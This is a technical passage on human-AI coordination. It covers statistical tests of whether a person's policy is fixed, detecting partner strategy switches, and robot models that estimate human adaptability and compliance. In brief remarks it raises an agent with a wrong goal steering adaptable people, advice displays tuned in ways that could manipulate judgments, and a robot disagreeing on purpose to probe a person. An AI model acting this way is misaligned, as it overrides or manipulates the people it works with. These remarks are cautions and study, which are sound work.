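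An agent can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate its partner. The person in the opening section starts taking most bowls only after the first two passes, so they look like a poor partner in any recording that ends after those passes. An agent trained on such recordings fetches onions for ten rounds and misses the 18 extra points it could have earned by passing.

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) proves that a policy that is optimal when the agent's actions take effect directly is generally no longer optimal when a partner can intervene and change them.

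Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. In Cramped Room, people learned that self-play agents always carried soup to the counter by the same route, and moved out of the agents' way. An agent trained with a clone could not learn to rely on people adapting to it, because the clone never adapts.

If the state includes the history of play, the person's response to each history is a fixed rule, and the agent can again plan around it. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces human proxies for Hanabi built this way from more than 100,000 games. A proxy's network weights do not change during a game, but its next action depends on everything its partner has done so far, so an unexpected hint can change how it plays afterwards. Other researchers can test their agents with these proxies in 1,000 games through a controlled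 server, which stops them from training on the test partner.

However, the error e now has to be small for every history, including those that only a new kind of agent would produce. These proxies were trained only on games between people who shared a family of conventions, so their reactions to a partner with very different habits are largely extrapolation.

Models that use history predict people better than models that don't. Laidlaw and colleagues found this with their Minecraft builders, although their theory assumed a human policy that depends only on the present state and the goal. History could improve prediction even if people didn't adapt to the assistant, because it also shows what kind of person is playing. Someone who has worked quickly for the last minute will probably work quickly in the next one, whatever the assistant does.

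## Testing whether a person's policy is fixed

To show that a person adapts, an experimenter has to change what the agent does and check whether the person's choices change as a result. Researchers use "fixed" in different ways, and what counts as a change depends on which meaning they use.

### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose an agent passes bowls to three people.

| | Chance of taking a passed bowl |
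|---|---|
| State-only policy | 0.6 in every round |
| Reactive rule | 0.9 if the agent also passed a bowl in the previous round, otherwise 0.3 |
| Learning | 0.3 at first, rising as the person finds out that passed bowls save time |

The reactive person's behaviour follows the agent's, but the rule behind it never changes. When someone learns, the rule itself changes.

Whether a person who reacts to their partner's moves has a fixed policy depends on the definition of "fixed". *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) notes that the literature uses "change" in different senses. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, call tit-for-tat a stationary strategy. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so the strategy depends on past moves but not on time.

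In their formal definition, a function τ maps the history of play h to a player's policy τ(h), and the player does not adapt if τ(h) is the same policy for every history. Whether a player counts as adapting therefore depends on what a policy may take as input. If a policy may depend on the partner's last move, tit-for-tat is a single policy, and the player does not adapt. If a policy may depend only on the task state, the same player switches between "always cooperate" and "always defect", which is abrupt adaptation.

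A person who learns can still count as having a fixed policy. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) defines a strategy as an initial policy plus a procedure for updating it, and that procedure can stay the same while the policy changes. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, likewise let a single "type" of player learn and change over time. If a policy may depend on a person's entire history, everyone has a fixed policy and no experiment could show otherwise.

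A testable claim therefore has to state what the policy may depend on, such as the task state and the last k rounds. The state-only policy has k = 0. To test for a reactive rule with k = 1, an experimenter can recreate the same state and previous round early and late in a session. The reactive person takes the bowl equally often both times, while the person who learns changes how often they take it. But a rule with a longer memory could also produce such a change, so the data can only exclude rules up to a certain memory length.

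The agent also has to behave in ways that reveal whether the person's policy is fixed. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. With a human partner, 40 percent of people played tit-for-tat and 15 percent always cooperated. With an AI partner, nobody played tit-for-tat and 40 percent always cooperated. People may react less to an AI. But tit-for-tat and constant cooperation produce the same moves when the partner never betrays, so a partner who always cooperates can make a reactive person look fixed.

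### Changing the agent's policy

The direct test is to switch the agent's policy at random, without telling the person, and compare the person's choices in matched states. If g₁ and g₂ are the agent's two policies, a state-only human policy implies

P(b | s, g₁) = P(b | s, g₂)

for every human action b and every state s.

Suppose a bowl is available in 30 rounds with each agent. The person takes it 18 times with agent A and 9 times with agent B. The shares are 0.6 and 0.3, and the overall share is 27/60 = 0.45. If the rounds are independent, the standard test for two proportions gives

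z = (0.6 − 0.3) / √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/30 + 1/30)) = 2.3,

and p = 0.02. Someone who behaved the same way with both agents would show a difference this large about one time in fifty.

However, "a bowl is available" may not describe the state in enough detail. Suppose agent A usually leaves the bowl near the person, and agent B usually leaves it at the far end of the counter.

| | Near bowls taken | Far bowls taken | All bowls taken |
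|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 16 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 18 of 30 |
| Agent B | 4 of 5 | 5 of 25 | 9 of 30 |

The person takes 80 percent of near bowls and 20 percent of far ones with both agents. A policy that depends only on the state explains the whole difference in the person's behavior, because the two agents produced different states.

Comparing near bowls only with near bowls solves this problem, but states can also differ in unrecorded ways. For example, the person might reach the counter in time with agent B only when they are in a hurry. Probe rounds are a safer comparison. The experimenter resets the kitchen to the same starting state and has both agents act identically for one round, so only the past differs.

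### Counting rounds and counting switches

The calculation also treats 60 choices by one person like single choices by 60 people. Someone who has just walked to the dispenser may go there again out of habit, whatever the agent does. If the correlation between one choice and the next is 0.3, and it fades steadily over later rounds, 30 rounds carry about as much information as

30 × (1 − 0.3) / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 16

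independent ones. The value of z then falls to 1.7, and p rises to 0.09. Strictly speaking, a habit already violates a state-only policy, because the choice depends on the person's own past. But it isn't adaptation, since the agent did not cause it.

The number of switches can matter more than the number of rounds. If the person plays 30 rounds with one agent and then 30 with the other, only the order of the agents is randomized, so anything else that changed halfway through could have produced the same result.

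*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) studies this problem in experiments that switch a whole market back and forth between two conditions. In its example, a ride-hailing company tests two fares on 20,000 requests. The company chooses the fare at random for each block of 1,000 requests, so it has only 20 independent assignments.

A randomisation test compares the observed difference with the differences that other random assignments would have given. Suppose an experimenter splits 60 rounds into six blocks of ten and gives each of two agents three blocks at random. There are 20 ways to do this, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. Ten blocks of six rounds, with five per agent, allow 252 arrangements, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.008. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that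 precision depends on the total number of assignments.

Switching agents more often gives the person less time to respond to each one. The person in the opening section takes the first two passed bowls with probability 0.3 and later ones with probability 0.9. If they started afresh after each switch, they would show no adaptation in blocks of two rounds. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) recommends frequent switching when errors are positively correlated, but longer intervals when the present state doesn't capture everything that carries over from the past. Liu and Zhong discard the first few periods after a switch. In blocks of five rounds, discarding the first two would raise this person's average probability of taking a bowl from 0.66 to 0.9, but would throw away 40 percent of the data.

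Carryover is a nuisance when testing fares, but it is evidence of adaptation when testing whether a person's policy is fixed. Liu and Zhong test for carryover by holding the present condition fixed and checking whether an earlier condition still affects the results. In the kitchen, this means comparing rounds with agent B after a block with agent A to rounds with agent B after another block with agent B. If the person takes more bowls after agent A in otherwise identical states, their choice depends on how the agent behaved earlier, which rules out a policy based only on the current state. If there is no clear difference, the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

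### Practice, fatigue and a return to the first agent

People also improve at a game whoever they play with. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), people played a card game that depended on timing. Their success rate rose over 110 cards with all five types of partner, but the rise was significant or nearly significant with only two. If the partner had changed halfway through, this improvement could have looked like adaptation to the new one. Fatigue can also look like adaptation, for example if a tired person stops walking to the far counter.

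Returning to the first agent helps separate these explanations. Suppose the person takes 18 of 30 bowls with agent A, then 9 of 30 with agent B, and then plays 30 more rounds with agent A.

| Bowls taken after the return | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| About 18 | The person responds to the present agent |
| Clearly fewer than 9 | Fatigue or another steady trend |
| About 9 | A lasting change, which agent B may or may not have caused |

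In the last case, the person may have found a quicker route to the dispenser because agent B was unhelpful, or just by chance. A control group that stays with agent A throughout can help tell these explanations apart. If people in this group also start taking fewer bowls after 30 rounds, agent B probably didn't cause the change.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) tested whether an AI cook adapts by switching its partner's strengths once. The partner was fast at one task and slow at another for the first 300 time steps, and the reverse for the next 300. In all three kitchens, soup production recovered after the switch, and the partner spent most of its time on the task it was now good at. A single switch works better for testing an AI agent than a person, because researchers can run the same trained agent many times from the same starting point,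 while people remember their earlier games.

### Testing one particular policy

Instead of comparing two agents, a researcher can compare a person's actions with the predictions of a specific model. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that runs while the players interact:

1. Choose a hypothesised policy, which gives the probability of every action after each history of play. For example, the person takes a passed bowl with probability 0.8.
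2. Use this policy to draw an imaginary action for every round the person has played.
3. Score the real and the imaginary sequence by how well each fits the hypothesis.
4. Subtract the imaginary sequence's score from the real one's after each round, and average these differences. This is the test statistic.
5. Draw N more imaginary sequences and calculate the same statistic for each. Fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the results.
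6. Reject the hypothesis if the real statistic lies far enough out on this curve that p < 0.01. Repeat the test as new actions come in.

They tried three score functions. The first, z₁, divides the probability of the chosen action by that of the likeliest action and averages over the rounds. The second, z₂, is 1 minus the expected gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The third, z₃, measures how far the observed frequencies overlap with the predicted ones. For the bowl hypothesis, the scores are:

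| | Person takes 8 of 10 bowls | Person takes 5 of 10 bowls |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| z₂ | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| z₃ | 1.00 | 0.70 |

An ordinary binomial test is enough for this case. Someone with q = 0.8 takes five or fewer of ten bowls about 3 percent of the time, which is too often to reject the hypothesis at the 0.01 level. The longer procedure is useful when the predicted probabilities change from round to round, because no single frequency represents them.

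In step 6, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy approximate the p-value by dividing the height of the curve at the observed value by its height at the peak. On a normal curve, this ratio reaches 0.01 at 3.0 standard deviations, whereas the usual two-sided test rejects at 2.6. A single test is therefore less likely to raise a false alarm than the usual test at the same threshold, though repeating it throughout a session gives more chances for one.

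In their first experiment, they simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each between players with randomly generated action probabilities. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. With most combinations of score functions, the test made the right decision in nearly 100 percent of time steps, even with 20 possible actions. z₃ alone did very badly at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because these random policies all use every action about equally often in the long run. Fifty imaginary sequences were enough, and ten still gave an average accuracy of 90 percent.

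These players ignored each other, but the second experiment used players that adapt, in 78 games with two actions per player. The test usually kept correct hypotheses but was much less reliable at rejecting wrong ones. Often the other player never created the situations in which the hypothesis and the true policy differed. Similarly, an agent that passes a bowl in every round cannot find out what the person does after a round without one. Accuracy improved when the other player moved at random, especially if the tested policies were decision trees, but remained fairly low for neural networks.

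Rejecting a hypothesis shows that the model is wrong, but it doesn't show that the person adapts, because they may have a different fixed policy. To test for adaptation, a researcher can fit a state-only policy to play with agent A and test it on play with agent B, but the test has to allow for error in the fit. In the example, the fitted probability is 18/30 = 0.6. If the researcher treats this as exact, 9 bowls out of 30 with agent B gives z = 3.4 and a p-value of about 0.001. Comparing the two samples, which allows for the error, gives a p-value of 0.02.

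### When every candidate is wrong

A Bayesian agent with several candidate policies has no such test built in, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between the two kinds of people from the earlier example, who take a passed bowl with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and the person takes 18 of 30 bowls. Each bowl taken multiplies the odds by 9 and each refusal divides them by 9, so the odds in favour of 0.9 become

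9¹⁸ / 9¹² = 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1.

The agent is now almost certain that this person takes nine bowls in ten. Yet someone who did would take 18 or fewer out of 30 only about once in 65,000 sessions. The agent is this confident because the other candidate fits the data even worse, and no one could tell from its belief alone that both candidates are wrong.

Albrecht and colleagues show that the usual update can also fail if a person switches between candidate policies. Suppose one candidate always takes the bowl and the other never does. If the person takes the bowl once and refuses it once, both candidates get a probability of zero, and the belief is undefined. Adding up the probabilities of the observed actions instead of multiplying them avoids this, but can give the wrong answer for someone who never switches. In their example, the person always chooses the same action. One candidate also always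 chooses that action, while the other chooses between two actions at random. The belief in the correct candidate settles at ⅔ instead of 1.

### Detecting a switch during play

An agent can detect a change by comparing a model's predictions with a window of the person's recent actions, as several methods described in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* do. Suppose q = 0.8 in the model, and the agent raises an alarm if the person takes four or fewer of the last ten bowls. If the person has not changed, each window has a 0.6 percent chance of a false alarm. If q drops to 0.3, the expected count falls by half a bowl per round, so it takes eight rounds to fall from 8 to the threshold of 4. With a five-round window, the threshold must be one or fewer to keep about the same false-alarm rate. The agent then raises the alarm only about half the time, even when all five rounds come after the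 drop.

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* that frequency counts require many visits to the same state, which a short game does not provide. Their method keeps a running error for each known policy. For every observed action, it adds 1 minus the probability the policy assigned to that action, then subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness. With a strictness setting of 0.9, the error for a policy with q = 0.9 rises by 0.69 when a bowl is refused and falls by 0.11 when one is taken. If the alarm threshold is 2, three refusals in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

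The method was tested in a game where two predators each have to catch one of two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps. The other averaged 90 points per episode with the method, and 60 with a single policy from ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the method's list of possible partner policies contained exactly the two that the partner used, and nobody has a complete list of a person's possible policies.

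*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) instead groups strategies learned from training data and tracks which group predicts the partner best. It uses a fixed-share algorithm, which allows for the partner changing strategy several times during a game. Suppose the agent from the last example redistributes 5 percent of its belief evenly between its two candidates after every round. The odds in favour of 0.9 then never exceed 39 to 1, however many bowls the person takes, and two refusals are enough to reverse them. With ordinary Bayesian updating, if the person had taken ten bowls, it would take more than ten refusals to reverse the odds.

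*Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for detecting changes in behaviour, using two simulated robot arms in a shared workspace. Partway through each of 1,200 episodes, one arm switched between four kinds of behaviour, for example from helping the other arm to blocking it. Responding to detected switches reduced the average number of later collisions per episode from 2.34 to 1.11.

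| Method | Switches detected within three steps |
|---|---|
| UA-ToM, their own method | 85.7% |
| Transformer network | 82.5% |
| Bayesian changepoint detection | 58.1% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 33.2% |
| Bayesian model of the partner's type | 30.4% |

They report that every method detected all switches within five steps, but by their own figures the GRU took six or more steps in the slowest quarter of cases. The learned detectors had also trained on the same twelve kinds of switch that appeared in the test, with labels showing when each switch happened, and nobody has such labels for people.

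None of these detectors shows why a partner changed. In these robot tests, the program picked the time of the switch at random, so a perfect detector would have found 1,200 switches, none of which were adaptation. A person willing to follow several policies may also switch between them out of boredom. To attribute a switch to the agent, the experimenter still has to vary the agent's policy at random.

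### What a short session can supply

If a bowl is available twice a minute, a half-hour session gives 60 rounds, as in the example with two agents. This is a small sample for a single person.

| Method | What it needs | Is half an hour enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two agents, 0.6 against 0.3 | 84 independent rounds for an 80% chance of p < 0.05, or about 156 with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring choices | Not reliably: 60 independent rounds give a 65% chance |
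| Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test | A complete hypothesis and an agent that creates varied situations | Only for large errors in the hypothesis |
| Window of ten rounds | A good model of the person before the change | Yes, for a large and lasting change |
| Running error or fixed share | A list that includes policies close to the person's | Yes, if the list is good |
| Learned detector | Many examples of switches with known times | No, it needs training data from elsewhere |

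The accuracy that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy report is hard to apply to such a short session. A test that is right in 99 percent of 10,000 steps is wrong in 100 of them, and the whole session has fewer than 100 rounds.

Testing more people can make up for short sessions. If ten people each play with both agents in random order, and nine of them take more bowls with agent A, a sign test gives p = 0.02 without assuming that each person's rounds are independent. This tests whether people tend to respond to the difference between the agents, but it cannot identify which of the ten adapted. If half of them took more bowls with agent A and half took more with agent B, the result would not be significant even if all ten had adapted.

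## Estimating how readily a person switches strategy

An agent with a new human partner has to decide within a few steps whether to keep its own strategy or adopt the person's. The better choice depends on the person's adaptability, the probability that they switch to the agent's strategy when the two strategies conflict.

The review *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025) lists experiments from as early as 2005 on how people and machines adjust to each other. Work that treats a person's adaptability as a number to estimate during the task started in 2016 with *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues.

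### Modes and memory

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) explains the model using the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot can leave facing the door, which gives its sensor a clear view, or facing away from it. Each option is a mode, a joint strategy that specifies what both partners do. The table does not move if the partners try to turn it in opposite directions.

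Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that people consider only the last k steps, because they have little time to think about the whole history. The model takes each partner's current mode to be the one that partner followed most often in those steps. At the next step, the person follows the robot's mode with probability α, their adaptability, and their own with probability 1 − α. This rule is reactive in the sense of the previous section, because the person's moves depend on the robot's but α stays the same.

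The choice of k matters. In a pilot study with 30 people and k = 1, the person switched to the robot's mode just as the robot switched to theirs in 23 percent of cases. The person then went back to their first choice, which the robot had been following one step earlier. With k = 1, this return counted as adaptation, so the robot kept insisting on its own mode with someone who didn't want to switch.

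The main experiment used k = 3, which avoided this mistake. However, with two modes, each extra step of memory multiplies the number of possible histories by four. A longer memory also makes the robot slower to respond when the person really does change.

### When to insist and when to yield

The robot treats α as a hidden variable and updates its belief about α after each of the person's moves. Suppose α can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the three values are initially equally likely. A person refuses to switch with probability 1 − α, so each refusal multiplies the three beliefs by 1, 0.5 and 0. After two refusals, the beliefs are in the ratio 1 to 0.25 to 0, which gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

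| Refusals so far | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Chance of a switch at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column is the average of α under the robot's belief. Suppose the robot's strategy is worth 1 point more than the person's, and each further step of disagreement subtracts 0.12 points. Ignoring discounting, the robot should insist as long as the chance of a switch is above 0.12, so it insists after the first refusal and yields after the second. It has no reason to resume insisting later, because every refusal lowers the chance of a switch.

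Insisting also gives the robot information about the person. In a task with several stages, at a stage where disagreement does little harm, the robot might even disagree with a person who is doing the right thing to learn how they will react when more is at stake.

All of this assumes that the robot knows which strategy is better. But in the cooking problem, only the person knows what counts as a good result, so a high α would be a reason for caution. An agent with the wrong goal could easily lead an adaptable person towards it.

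### Who switched, and what it cost in trust

The table-carrying experiment took place online, with videos of the robot. The researchers included only people who initially preferred the strategy they had designated as worse, which left 69 participants. One group worked with a robot that always insisted on the better strategy, and another with a robot that estimated each participant's adaptability. In the third group, the person and the robot swapped roles for a round so that the robot could learn the person's preference, a method called cross-training.

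With the robot that estimated adaptability, 13 of 23 people (57 percent) ended up using the better strategy, compared with 6 of 23 (26 percent) after cross-training (p = 0.036). A standard correction for small samples raises the p-value to 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

People rated the robot that estimated adaptability as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048), though they were not significantly more satisfied. Their trust in it was no worse than after cross-training, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale.

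The share of people who switch depends on how long the robot holds out, as well as on α. For example, someone with α = 0.2 has a 67 percent chance of switching at least once in five disagreements. The experiment did not include a robot that insisted for a fixed number of steps and then yielded to everyone. Such a robot might have done as well without estimating anything.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, applied the idea to a real robot arm that people steered with a joystick. Only the arm's movements affect the task, so a robot rewarded only for the result would ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore penalized the robot 0.32 points for each step of disagreement. The better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10. By the simple rule above, a robot with these numbers would yield after one refusal.

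The person's goal was also harder to infer. Pushing the joystick forward could mean that they wanted either of two bottles, so the robot kept a joint belief about the goal and α. The robot's movements were just as ambiguous to the person, and in the model people switch only to the extent that they recognise where the robot is heading.

The 51 participants first chose which bottle to clear from a table, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. Each participant then did the task three times with one robot.

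| Robot | People | Went for the better bottle | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for the better bottle | 18 | All, because the arm ignored them | Lowest |
| Estimates adaptability | 16 | 9 in the last trial, 12 at least once | 3.94 out of 5 |
| Follows the person's preference | 17 | 2 at least once | Highest, but not significantly |

The performance scores differed significantly in the expected order, but that order was nearly guaranteed because the score only recorded which bottle the arm took. People still trusted a robot that sometimes resisted them, which is a more useful result. However, the researchers had told the second and third groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. The first group apparently got no such warning, which could explain part of its lower trust.

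Later work has relaxed several assumptions of the 2016 model. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) deals with people who change goals partway through a task for reasons of their own. In one cooking example, the robot fetched yogurt and a glass for the first recipe. When the person put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, the robot recognised the new recipe and fetched oatmeal. Other studies have questioned whether people adapt by copying the robot's strategy, and whether their readiness to adapt stays constant.

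### Adapting without copying

In his thesis, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) first discusses people who switch to the robot's strategy, then people who adapt to the robot without copying it. For example, someone who sees a robot knock over a bin will move the bin next time. They have responded to what they learned about the robot but may still know nothing about its other weaknesses.

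Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, model strategy switching as a repeated game with a shared score. The robot knows the true payoffs, while the person starts with mistaken beliefs about them. After each robot action, the person learns the payoffs for that action with probability α, and otherwise learns nothing. They then choose the best response to the robot's action, given what they believe. So α measures how likely the person is to learn from an outcome, which is different from how willing they are to give way.

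In the experiment, the person put cups in a blue bin while the robot cleared bottles. The robot could not see a green bin in its path, and it could push the blue bin off the table while reaching for the nearest bottle. It also could not lift the far bottle while that bottle was full of water. The score was the number of objects in the bins.

| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves the bin | Also empties the far bottle |
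|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot had three rounds, and the researchers set α to 0.9. Under the partial model, the best plan is to try both bottles at once and fail. This earns 0 in the first round, but the person then probably learns to empty the bottle, so the expected scores for the next two rounds are 3.6 and 3.96, for a total of 7.56.

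In the rival model, one outcome can teach the person the payoffs for every action. A robot using this model picks up the nearest bottle first, for 1 point, and then tries both, for an expected total of 8.56 under that model. But if people learn only about the action they have seen, the second round earns 0 and the expected total is 4.6.

With 60 participants, the partial model earned 42 percent more than its rival when the robot had to infer what people had learned. When the experimenter asked people after each round and entered the answer, the partial model earned 52 percent more. The payoffs above imply an advantage of 64 percent. In one of the groups with the rival model, four out of ten people emptied the bottle in the second round, before they had seen the robot fail to lift it, which helps explain why the measured advantage was smaller.

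The task favoured the partial model, because dropping a bin gives no clue that a full bottle is too heavy. In a kitchen, people may learn more from one failure. For example, a person who sees a robot drop a bowl might stop trusting it with plates too. Nikolaidis and colleagues found in simulations that the partial model's advantage shrinks over many rounds, since people eventually learn the true payoffs under either model.

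If the robot can tell what the person has learned, it can plan quickly. Once the person has learned the payoffs for at least one action, the robot's best policy is to repeat the most valuable action the person has learned about, until the end. If a better action were still worth teaching, the robot should have taught it earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it.

### Responses to interventions and advice

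Compliance, the chance that a person accepts a particular intervention, is narrower than adaptability. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, estimated compliance while people steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake. The robot could let a move stand, block it or make a different move, with or without an explanation. The person could then accept or oppose the robot's choice.

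The estimate uses a beta distribution, which works like a running count of acceptances and refusals. The count starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal, so the first estimate is 1/2. After two real refusals, it is 1/4. Like the ordinary Bayesian update in the previous section, a plain count reacts slowly if the person changes. Natarajan and colleagues let compliance depend on the history of the interaction, so it can change during the game. Before each intervention, their program simulates how the person might respond and searches for the robot action with the best expected result.

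Their first study shows why compliance alone is a poor goal. Thirty people tried five styles of robot intervention. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people least liked it doing so without explanation. They preferred a robot that blocked their move and explained why, although the explanations did not significantly improve scores.

In a second study, with 25 people in the analysis, the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than one with fixed rules for when to intervene, and people trusted it more. Seventeen of the 25 ranked it first. But the adaptive robot also planned further ahead than the fixed one, and only the simulations compared it with a planner that had no model of the person. The study with people therefore cannot show how much the compliance estimate contributed. Each person played just two rounds with each robot.

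Advice gives people more freedom than an intervention, because they can ignore it or move only part of the way towards it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-stage model that first predicts the probability that a person changes their answer, and then the size of the change. The researchers fitted the model to part of a data set with more than 30,000 interactions, in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and answered again.

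Responses run from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right). Suppose someone starts at 0.4 and has a 30 percent chance of changing by −0.6. They stay at 0.4 with probability 0.7 and end at −0.2, a wrong answer, with probability 0.3. A model that predicted only the average would give 0.22, a mildly confident right answer that this person never gives. The first stage counts changes in confidence as well as changes of answer, so its probability is higher than the chance of switching answers.

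The predicted response depends on how the system displays its advice, including how confident the AI appears. In a task about spotting sarcasm, simulated people were right 72.2 percent of the time with the original display and 73.3 percent with a tuned one, while the AI alone was right 77.6 percent of the time. A policy that chose when to consult a person, what to show them and how to combine the answers reached 80.6 percent while consulting people in 10 percent of cases. Most of the improvement therefore came from relying on the AI and choosing when to consult people, and little came from changing how they responded. The simulated answers came from the fitted model, so real people may respond differently. Gao and colleagues warn that such a system could manipulate people's judgments.

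Advice is most useful for measuring how readily people switch when it conflicts with their own view. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed a set of symptoms and then heard an AI's opinion. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2 percent when it agreed. They also took 1.8 times as long to decide after a contradiction.

Hesitation might give an agent an early hint that a person is about to change their mind. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found that people who took longer to respond after an AI's recommendation were more likely to revise their beliefs. But the extra time may be partly a result of deciding to revise, since people then had to work out how far to move a slider.

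### Is adaptability a trait?

The best evidence that readiness to switch is a stable trait comes from a repeated version of the table-carrying task with 43 people. About 20 switched to the robot's strategy in the first part, and all of them kept it in the second. Of the 23 who refused, only three switched in the second part, when the robot tried again. Their trust in the robot had risen by then, but so had their confidence that they could do the task their own way.

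Another experiment tested whether adaptability carries over to a different task. After carrying the table, 58 people had to pass the robot in a hallway without blocking each other. Of those who had refused to switch in the first task, 21 percent switched sides in the hallway, compared with 50 percent of those who had switched. The difference was statistically significant, but behaviour in the first task explained only about 12 percent of the variation in the second.

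A separate group of 65 people did only the hallway task, and 48 percent of them switched. Switching in the table task therefore barely helped predict what a person would do in the hallway. Refusing to switch did help, but everyone who refused had also seen the robot give in. One participant explained, "I knew the robot would change if I stood my ground." The refusers' low switching rate in the hallway may reflect what they had learned from the robot rather than stubbornness. If so, the person and the robot were each estimating how adaptable the other was.

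The results with the robot that always insisted are stronger evidence against a fixed trait. In the model, someone with α = 0 never switches, but everyone paired with this robot eventually did, because they could not finish the task otherwise. The researchers discarded incomplete sessions, so a few people may have given up instead. Even so, many people who would have held out against a yielding robot evidently switched when the robot would not yield. None of these experiments varied how much effort switching took, which was only a few clicks.

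Trust and self-confidence also predicted switching in the repeated task. Each extra point of initial trust on the five-point scale was associated with odds of switching about 4.6 times as high, and each extra point of self-confidence with odds about one-fifth as high. Compared with someone who has an even chance of switching, a similar person with one more point of trust would have an 82 percent chance, and one with one more point of self-confidence would have a 17 percent chance. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising someone's trust would make them switch.

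A constant α also implies that a person is equally likely to switch at every disagreement. But in *Becoming Team Members*, a study of people working with a virtual robot, people's behaviour stayed stable for a while and then changed suddenly, often after they had discovered or guessed something about how the robot behaved. If a person switches because they have just understood what the robot is doing, their earlier refusals are poor evidence of what they will do next.

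A single compliance rate may also mislead when people's accuracy depends on the situation. In the frozen-lake game, people could identify slippery squares correctly 40 percent of the time in fog and 90 percent of the time outside it, while the robot was right 75 percent of the time everywhere. A sensible person would accept the robot's corrections in fog and resist them elsewhere, so an average rate would be too low for fog and too high for clear conditions.

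An agent can still use α as a short-term estimate during the present task, but it should treat the estimate as less certain when the task, the stakes or its own behaviour changes. To find out how much of α reflects the person rather than the robot's earlier behaviour, researchers could randomly assign people to work first with a robot that yields or one that insists, then give everyone the same second task. If people who had worked with the yielding robot refused to switch more often, the difference would come from what they had learned from that robot.

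## Experiments on how people adapt, and at what cost

An estimate of how readily a person switches strategy doesn't measure how much effort the switch takes. Bhambri and colleagues tried to measure that effort in the study behind the bowl example. Twenty people, with an average age of 35, made onion soup with a helper agent in a modified version of Overcooked. Before playing, they read the rules, watched videos of several ways to share the work and practised with the controls.

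### Twenty people and a passed bowl

Each participant played two games with different instructions, then compared them in a questionnaire. In the "adaptive" game, participants read that the helper was carrying out certain actions and that they themselves were "expected to adapt". They could choose any available action at each step. In the "rigid" game, they read that the helper had a fixed plan. They also received their own plan, with the next action highlighted in red. The rigid game represents Specified Orchestration, in which the person has a single policy and the agent knows it.

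In the adaptive game, six people took a bowl that the agent had passed, and only two of them finished the soup. The paper doesn't explain what the other four did. All ten people who took a bowl from their own dispenser finished. Everyone who followed the fixed plan also finished.

People were also faster in the rigid game, but the paper gives four different pairs of times.

| Where the times appear | Adaptive game | Rigid game |
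|---|---|---|
| Main text, total time | 93 s | 46 s |
| Appendix text, total session | 121 s | 76 s |
| Appendix table, total session | 112 s | 81 s |
| Appendix table, active session | 82 s | 52 s |

Some of these figures must be wrong. Total time runs from a person's first action to their last, and the active session runs from opening the page to finishing, minus the time spent reading instructions. The active session should therefore be longer, but in the adaptive game it is 11 seconds shorter. Still, people probably did play the rigid game faster, since all four pairs of figures differ in the same direction and the differences in session time were statistically significant (p = 0.04 for the total and 0.03 for the active part). It is unclear whether the adaptive game took them twice as long or only 1.4 times as long.

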